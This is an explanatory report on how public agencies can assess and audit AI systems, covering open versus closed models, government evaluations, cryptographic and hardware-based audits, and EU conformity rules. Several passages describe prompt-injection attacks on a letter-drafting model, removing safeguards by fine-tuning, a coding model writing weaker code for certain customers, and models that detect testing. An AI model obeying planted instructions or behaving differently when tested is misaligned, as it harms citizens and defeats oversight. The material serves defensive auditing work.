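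Apertus does less well at answering citizens' questions. The Zurich agency Liip tested it in ZüriCityGPT, a search tool for information about the city. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* reports a match rate of 59% for the model, compared with 87% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Liip says Apertus still lags on faithfulness, which is how fully the sources support an answer. That is a serious weakness for drafting letters about benefits. Some errors came from the search software around the model, which in one case failed to find the latest population figure.

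A manager at Artificialy estimated that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. Its developers say they are not trying to compete with those models. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that full openness rules out some training data, which affects performance.

However, openness probably doesn't explain the whole gap. *Technical reports*, a set of lecture notes, compares models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Apertus 70B scored 65.2%, while Olmo 3 32B Think, a fully open American model with fewer than half as many weights, scored 86.4%. Another team reported a smaller gap, with 67.9% for Apertus and 80.1% for a later Olmo.

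### Where GSA and CISA draw the line

According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final GSA clause on language models counts a model as fully open only if its architecture, weights, code and training, validation and testing datasets are all publicly available for inspection. A model is open-weight if its weights are published but its training code and data are not. A third term, "Open-LLM Component", covers open source software that anyone may use, study, change and redistribute.

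The distinction between fully open and open-weight models affects foreign models most. Will reports that the main contractor does not have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to fully open models or open source components, but that this exception does not cover open-weight models. GSA's March draft was much stricter. Its ban on foreign AI extended to open source components, as Pullin and colleagues point out, so it would have kept Apertus out of government contracts.

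Companies had objected to the June draft's treatment of open models. Nvidia argued that a developer who publishes weights and never sees government data can't meet the draft's duties to protect that data, and that the draft would therefore exclude such developers from government work. Microsoft and Palantir also raised concerns about open models, and PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called these duties unworkable for open-weight developers. Nvidia cited a letter signed by more than 230 companies, including Google and OpenAI. Will quotes the letter's warning that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe", because they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

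Nvidia has an interest in the outcome because it sells chips used to run open models, but its point about the duties is sound. GSA largely accepted it by applying the clause only to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer that only posts weights online probably isn't a subcontractor under that definition, so the special exception for fully open models may have little practical effect.

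CISA made a similar distinction in its July 2026 advice to federal agencies on open source software. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software*, an agency should first check whether it can see enough of how the developer trained a model. If the developer doesn't disclose the training data and process, the agency should treat the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and manage its risks more strictly. This applies even if the weights have an open licence, because the agency still can't fully assess whether somebody manipulated the training.

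This advice is right about claims on training data. But claims about the running model and its error rates are much easier to check with an open-weight model than with a rented one, and an agency that treated the two kinds of model alike would waste that advantage.

### What does openness give an attacker?

If the drafting model were open, someone who wanted it to confirm a false entitlement could test letters with thousands of different hidden instructions on a private copy, then send the agency only the one that worked. With a closed service, the supplier may notice and block the attempts.

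Anyone who runs an open model can also remove its safeguards, for example by training it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. This doesn't alter the agency's copy, but it gives attackers a more useful tool. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights became public in November, performed about as well on three simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June.

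A developer can't recall a model after publishing it. If the Apertus team found a dangerous fault, it could publish a corrected version, but each user would have to install it. People have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, and the team's community lead told Swissinfo of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred modified versions, so the team probably couldn't warn everyone affected. An agency that uses an open model should assign someone to watch for corrected versions.

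Attackers can also use a public list of training sources to decide where to plant text for the model's next version. Apertus was trained on Wikipedia and web crawls, for example, but developers of closed models crawl the web too, so publishing the list mainly saves attackers some guesswork. Another risk is that somebody could alter a source file after the original training. An auditor who rebuilt the data with the developer's scripts would then examine different data from what the model was trained on, and might not notice unless the developer had also published hashes of the original files.

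### How did Chinese open-weight models do in official tests?

White House officials said in August 2026 that the government would, for now, review only closed models for security risks. But NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese open-weight models after their release. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use such models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

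| Model and date of test | Capability | Security or censorship |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every test | R1-0528 agents were 12 times more likely to obey planted instructions; with a common trick, the model answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Below leading US models at hacking and programming | Agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
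| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About eight months behind | No figures in the published evaluation |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to a US model released six months earlier | Resisted every public hijacking attack; answered more sensitive biology questions than US models |

Hijacking here means prompt injection. The DeepSeek figures come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by contrast, none of the 31 public attacks worked. When software searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. An agency therefore can't judge a model's security by its country of origin or by whether its weights are public.

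The tests also show why an agency shouldn't rely on a developer's own scores. DeepSeek's figures for V4 Pro put it level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's tests put it level with one about eight months old. On a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90%, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps secret, it scored 44%, well below GPT-5.5's 78%. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that suited its model, or the model may have seen some of the public questions in training.

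One criticism is that the security comparisons are unequal. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the American models through their companies' services, with the usual safety filters on, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers. CAISI acknowledges that the developers' own services might give different results. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the 2025 DeepSeek tests also used locally run weights. This set-up is a poor way to compare the companies' products, but it suits an agency that plans to run the weights itself, since it would have no filters unless it added them.

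CAISI is also not neutral. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary said the 2025 results made clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI's later reports seem more balanced. For example, it found that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

A bigger problem is that a model may behave differently for different customers. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to be hackable when the model was told it was working for an American defence contractor. This doesn't show that anyone planned the difference. A test that never names a customer would miss it, and the House Homeland Security Committee warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences of this kind.

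An agency with the weights can look for such differences itself by giving the model the same tasks under the agency's name and under a neutral one. Suppose 20% of the programs have a flaw under the neutral name and 23.8% under the agency's, a 19% relative increase. The agency would need about 1,850 programs under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. This test is practical on the agency's own servers, but a supplier's contract might not allow it.

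### How open should each system be?

For the drafting model, the agency has to weigh better evidence about the training data against the risk of more errors in its letters. Suppose it sends 100,000 letters a year and staff catch four in five wrong drafts. If a fully open model got 10% of drafts wrong instead of 5%, another 1,000 wrong letters would go out each year, and a complete record of the training data would not help the people who received them. The agency should test both models on its own letters before choosing. For a narrower task such as translation, a fully open model may be good enough, and running it locally keeps citizens' letters inside the agency.

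The agency already has much of what an open release of the fraud classifier would provide. It holds the weights and the old claims, and it can require the contractor to hand over the training code. Publishing all of this would let outsiders repeat the training cheaply, but it would also expose the citizens' benefit records used as training data. Removing names would not be enough to protect these citizens, because a 43-year-old widow with four children may be the only one in her town. Most of the text used to train Apertus was already public, so publishing it again exposes less, although some of it contains personal details.

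The classifier's weights could also reveal private information, because models tend to be more confident about cases they were trained on than about new ones. Someone who knew a neighbour's circumstances could enter them into the published classifier and look for unusual confidence. Since investigators had examined every claim in the training data, correctly guessing that the neighbour's claim was included would reveal that the neighbour had once been investigated for fraud. A simple formula trained on several hundred thousand claims would probably leak very little this way, while a large model trained on fewer claims could leak much more. The agency would have to test for this before publishing the weights, and would still face the risk of gaming.

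## Who can check a system that cannot be fully published?

Even if the benefits agency can't safely publish the fraud classifier's weights and training data, it can let others check the system. It can show the secret material to a few trusted people, or use cryptography or trusted hardware to prove a fact about it without showing it to anyone. With every method, the public still has to rely on somebody, even if only the people who labelled the test cases.

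### Showing the secrets to an auditor

The simplest arrangement is to let an auditor inspect the code, weights and data under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor can then run any test and follow up surprising results. Amsterdam gave reporters similar access to Smart Check. Article 74 of the AI Act lets EU regulators demand a high-risk system's source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and the supplier's data and documents were not enough.

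Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, doubt that relying on an outside auditor is often practical. The auditor needs rare expertise and strong security, and both the supplier and the users have to trust it. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, reached a similar view in *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024). It wanted the government to require audits of high-risk AI, but warned that the auditing field might be too immature to cover every such system. It expected the requirement to help the field mature, and also recommended certifying auditors and having them disclose their methods.

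An auditor reviewing a disputed decision two years later needs the version of the model that made it. Escrow can preserve that version. The supplier deposits a copy with a neutral company, which releases it after an agreed event, traditionally the supplier's bankruptcy. For the fraud classifier, the contract could add a court order or an audit as grounds for release. The deposit should include the weights, the threshold and the training code. The escrow company should also load the model and check its hash, because otherwise an incomplete deposit may go unnoticed until someone needs it.

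Escrow is harder when a supplier doesn't own everything it sells. In 2005 the voting machine maker Diebold withdrew from North Carolina after the state required makers to put all relevant software in escrow. Diebold said it could not hand over code belonging to other companies, such as Microsoft. A reseller of the drafting model would have the same problem, because it has never had the weights.

### Committing to the rules before using them

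*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) describes how an agency can keep its rules secret and still prove to a claimant that it did not change them afterwards to justify a decision. The agency publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rules before using them. For each decision, it then provides a zero-knowledge proof that those rules, applied to that person's data, produced that result. If a court later orders the agency to reveal the rules, the court can check them against the commitment.

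A commitment can also protect random selection. Suppose the agency checks 1% of claims at random, and an official wants to make sure that a neighbour's claim is among them. The agency can prevent this by committing to a secret number and combining it with a public lottery draw held afterwards:

seed = H( agency's secret number, lottery result )

H is the hash function, and the seed determines which claims the computer selects. The official can't predict the lottery result, and the lottery's operator doesn't know the secret number.

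These proofs show that the agency followed its rules, but the rules may be unfair. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replies to Kroll and colleagues that bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code. A classifier trained on biased records could consistently repeat the bias, and every proof would still be valid.

### ZkAudit: proven answers about hidden data

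ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, lets an outsider ask questions about a secret model and its training data. The supplier first publishes a hash of every training example. A public source of random numbers sets the order of the examples in training, so the supplier can't arrange them to steer the result. The supplier then trains the model and publishes a zero-knowledge proof of the training, along with a hash of the final weights.

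The auditor's question takes the form of a function F, which is an exact calculation on the data, the weights or both. The supplier runs it and publishes the result:

answer = F( hidden data, hidden weights )

A second proof shows that the supplier calculated the answer correctly from the data and weights behind the published hashes. The auditor learns the answer and the model's general design, which ZkAudit does not hide.

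Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on small models. One was a film recommender trained on about 900,000 ratings. The others were image classifiers, and the version they timed in most detail has about 3.5 million weights. For that version, proving one training step on a single image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on how precisely the system stored numbers. Checking the proof took a hundredth of a second. They estimated the cost of several audits from cloud computing prices:

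| Question | Size of the audit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recommender rank a film suspiciously low? | 600 samples, accurate to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same question, answered more precisely | 14,979 samples, accurate to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Do the training images resemble a copyright holder's work? | 1,020 images | $108 |
| How would recommendations change if the inputs or settings had been different? | Two proven training runs of the recommender | $8,456 |

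The two lowest figures must leave out the proof of training, since one proven run cost about $4,200, judging by the last audit. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. This comparison is too favorable to ZkAudit, because a small film recommender is far simpler than a large company.

An auditor could use the same method to ask what share of the fraud classifier's training claims came from carers. Somebody would have to vet the questions, because a function that prints the whole dataset is also valid. Questions that are harmless individually can also reveal secrets in combination. If an auditor asks how many of a town's claims investigators marked as fraudulent, then asks again leaving out widows with four children, the difference between the two counts may expose one woman's record. ZkAudit also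 offers no protection against data poisoning.

### Attestable Audits: a secret test of a secret model

Zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow for the drafting model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls them computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights, and proposes trusted hardware instead. It builds on a method from Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, which works as follows:

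1. A trusted execution environment starts a published program and issues a signed report of what it has loaded.
2. The supplier and the auditor check the report. The supplier then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The program runs the test and releases a single overall score.
4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and the program publishes it in a log.

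The auditor tests the model without seeing its weights or showing the supplier the test questions. When the model later answers a member of the public, the hardware can sign another statement showing that the audited model wrote the answer. Together, these steps would support the claims about the model's error rate and about which model is running.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud, using a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The protected environment had no graphics chip and little memory, so they compressed the weights to 4 bits:

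| | Protected environment, compressed model | Ordinary graphics chip, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, producing 1,000 test letters of 300 tokens each would take about 45 hours and cost $17, compared with 25 minutes and 36 cents on the graphics chip. That is slow, but cheap enough for an annual test. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with a protected mode to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times the normal price.

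The difference in accuracy matters more. It comes partly from the compression, but the method allows a supplier to have a compressed copy audited and then run the full model, on the basis that the copy approximates it well enough. An agency should insist that the supplier run the copy the auditor tested.

The agency also has to trust the hardware's maker, which is Amazon for the prototype, and attackers have forged reports from other makers' chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which report to believe, but a single compromised chip could then leak the model and the test.

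### Publishing the classifier's error rate but not its rules

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which people want to trust only the cryptography and keep evidence they can check again later. An annual test of the fraud classifier fits that description. Suppose the classifier is a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a claim and ends in a score. The agency could proceed like this:

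1. On 1 June, it publishes a commitment to the tree and the threshold of 0.8.
2. On 1 July, it publishes the root of a hash tree covering every claim it received in June. A public lottery draw then selects 4,000 of them.
3. Two investigators label each selected claim without seeing its score, and the agency commits to the labels.
4. The agency runs the tree on the 4,000 claims. It publishes the four counts of right and wrong results, with a proof that it calculated them from the committed tree, claims and labels.

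Anyone could then confirm that the classifier wrongly flagged 198 of 3,960 honest claims and missed 4 of 40 fraudulent ones, without the agency revealing which tests the decision tree applies. A claimant with a receipt could check that the June list included their claim, which would make it risky for the agency to leave out awkward cases.

Computing such a proof is practical. According to *VeriLoRA* (2025), a system called zkDT took 250 seconds to prove the accuracy of a 23-level decision tree on 5,000 test cases, and the proof was only 287 kilobytes. Many real classifiers combine many trees, and 100 trees of this size would take about seven hours if the time grew in proportion.

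The agency has to commit to the tree before the lottery draw. A supplier that knows the test claims in advance can build a tree that memorises the right answers and still produce a valid proof of high accuracy. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) criticises zkDT's design for a gap of this kind when the test data is public, and notes that a proof of training does not close it. The general scheme that Peng and colleagues describe also uses public test data. The agency has to keep the test claims hidden anyway, because they are people's benefit records.

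*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposes connecting the test to live decisions by checking that the model in service has the same hash as the tested model. A claimant who appeals could ask for this check on their own score.

The proof can't show whether the investigators labelled the claims correctly. A public audit office could recheck a few hundred labels without seeing the tree, but the public would have to trust that office.

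### Whose word should count?

| Checker | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Knows the model best | Profits from a good result |
| The agency itself | Has live cases and the outcomes of appeals | May depend on the system and prefer not to publish |
| Independent laboratory | Can give competing products the same test | Tests only the version it receives, and its client may control publication |
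| Regulator | Can demand evidence and impose penalties | Often steps in only after something has gone wrong |

Independent measurement is not enough if the client controls publication, as the wait of about 20 months for the National Physical Laboratory's face recognition results showed. An agency that commissions a test should therefore agree in advance that the laboratory will publish the results on a fixed date, whatever they are.

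The agency is still best placed to measure errors in live use, because it sees which decisions claimants successfully challenge. An outside body can choose the sample, recheck some of the labels and publish the figures.

### The United States drops its uniform supplier declaration

In 2022, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to have their software suppliers sign a declaration that they followed certain secure development practices. The policy was a response to the SolarWinds breach, in which alleged Russian hackers got into government agencies. OMB withdrew it on 23 January 2026 in memorandum M-26-05.

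In OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), director Russell Vought called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own risks, and neglected insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a full inventory of their software and hardware and write their own assurance policies. They may keep using the old form or require vendors to provide a software bill of materials on request. For a cloud platform, the bill should cover the software running in production.

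Nick Leiserson, a cybersecurity official under President Biden, disputed that the form was a burden. CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo* cites a government estimate that the form took three hours and 20 minutes to complete. SAFECode, a software industry body, had wanted the form to cover more practices, but its director agreed that it was not especially burdensome. Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, adds that the form gave agencies a consistent baseline without taking up the time of their scarce experts.

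Other parts of the industry welcomed the change. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told Cybersecurity Dive that suppliers with many products and versions faced a lot of paperwork, and that some agencies had asked companies to vouch for products the companies no longer supported. But Schwartz warned that separate rules for each agency could increase the burden. James Lewis, a former government official, thought suppliers' real concern was their liability for false statements.

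If Lewis is right, the form had some force even though suppliers did not have to submit evidence with it, because a signed statement is easier to enforce than a sales brochure. OMB's memo gives no evidence that the form failed to improve security, and the memo's critics cited none that it had worked.

The form covered how suppliers develop software. It did not cover training data or error rates, so its withdrawal removes little evidence about AI. But agencies that buy AI must now design more of their own checks. A large department may have staff who can specify a test inside trusted hardware, but a small one might have relied on the common form and could end up asking suppliers for no evidence.

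### When does the EU require an outside assessor?

The EU's AI Act has two procedures for assessing a high-risk system before it goes on the market. In the first, called internal control, the supplier checks its own quality management, documentation and design process against the law. In the second, an organisation approved by a national authority, called a notified body, examines the quality management and the documentation. AI in products such as medical devices instead follows the assessment rules for those products, which can also require a notified body.

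The European Commission's *Annex VII* allows the notified body to examine the training and test data, and requires it to run its own tests if the supplier's don't satisfy it. The body can also demand access to the model once it has exhausted other reasonable means.

The rules for choosing a procedure are in European Commission's *Article 43*. Most public uses need only internal control:

| Public use | Who assesses the system |
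|---|---|
| Deciding on benefits | Supplier |
| School admissions and exam marking | Supplier |
| Police evidence, asylum applications and court decisions, without biometrics | Supplier |
| Biometric systems, such as searching for faces in a database | Supplier, if it fully applies official EU technical standards; otherwise a notified body |
| The same biometric systems, for police, immigration or asylum authorities | Supplier, on the same condition; otherwise the public authority that supervises the market |

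Among the uses in the table, outside assessment is therefore compulsory only for biometric systems, and only if the supplier doesn't fully apply the standards or the standards are missing or restricted. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards are late. It left the procedures in the table unchanged. If the standards are still not ready in December 2027, every supplier of high-risk biometric systems will need an outside assessor.

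The fraud classifier's supplier, by contrast, can assess its own work. This is hard to justify, since fraud classification is much less well measured than face recognition. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other high-risk uses, but must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

Outside assessors are also only a partial solution. Except in policing, immigration and asylum, the supplier can choose which notified body assesses its system, which gives assessors a commercial reason to be lenient. The Act also sets no minimum accuracy for them to enforce.

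### What carries over from scales and speed cameras?

Governments have long regulated measuring instruments whose inner workings the public never sees. Shoppers trust a shop's scales without reading the software because the law combines several checks. In type approval, an approved body tests a sample of the design. The law also sets a maximum permissible error. An official seal shows whether anyone has opened the instrument, and inspectors retest it at intervals.

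A common type of shop scale that weighs in steps of 5 grams is allowed an error of at most 2.5 grams on a kilogram of apples when new, and 5 grams in use. In Germany, a speed camera in use is allowed an error of at most 3 km/h at speeds up to 100 km/h, and 3% above that. Officials generally test each camera every year.

| Control | Counterpart for the fraud classifier | How well it carries over |
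|---|---|---|
| Type approval | An independent test of one version before use | Well, until the version changes |
| Maximum permissible error | A legal limit on the false positive and false negative rates | Partly, because it limits a rate and not each result |
| Seal | A published hash and remote attestation | Well, if the seal also covers the threshold and other settings |
| Periodic re-testing | A new test on recent claims | Well, but each test needs fresh labels |

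Of the safeguards used for measuring instruments, seals are the best suited to AI. EU rules already require instruments such as electricity meters to identify their critical software and keep evidence of any interference. An agency could adopt the same rule for AI with existing technology.

The maximum permissible error is harder to apply to AI systems because a scale measures one quantity. An inspector can put a certified 1-kilogram weight on it and know what it should read. A fraud classifier has no such reference, because its test labels are investigators' opinions. A scale is also predictable between test points, so if it is accurate at 1 and 2 kilograms, it will almost certainly be accurate at 1.5. A classifier can handle two claims correctly and still fail on one that seems to lie between them.

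The German authorities subtract the permitted error from the camera's reading, so they treat a driver measured at 60 km/h as having driven at 57. An agency can't make the same allowance for a claimant, because a score of 0.83 is not a measurement with a known margin of error. It can only limit how often the classifier is wrong across many claims. Suppose the law required the whole confidence interval for the false positive rate to be below 6%. The classifier would pass overall, with an interval of 4.4% to 5.7%, but the test could not show that it met the limit for carers, for whom the interval is 1.4% to 16.5%.

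AI systems are also difficult to check because they change often. A supplier may update a language model every few months, while a scale can keep the same design for years. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but for a system that keeps learning, it exempts changes the supplier specified in the first assessment. An agency could similarly approve quarterly retraining of the fraud classifier in advance, if each new version must pass a fresh test before use.

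Type approval can also fail if a product can detect that it is being tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory conditions and reduce their emissions only then. A supplier could train a model to do the same, so inspectors should test it on live cases that are indistinguishable from its ordinary work.

Even an approved instrument can give a wrong result in an individual case. In 2019, the constitutional court of the German state of Saarland overturned a driver's speeding penalty because the camera had not stored the raw data needed to check the reading. Other German courts largely did not follow that ruling and kept accepting readings from approved cameras without the raw data. Fraud scores deserve less trust than speed readings, so an agency should keep the inputs, the score and the model version for every claim it flags,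 and let claimants challenge them.
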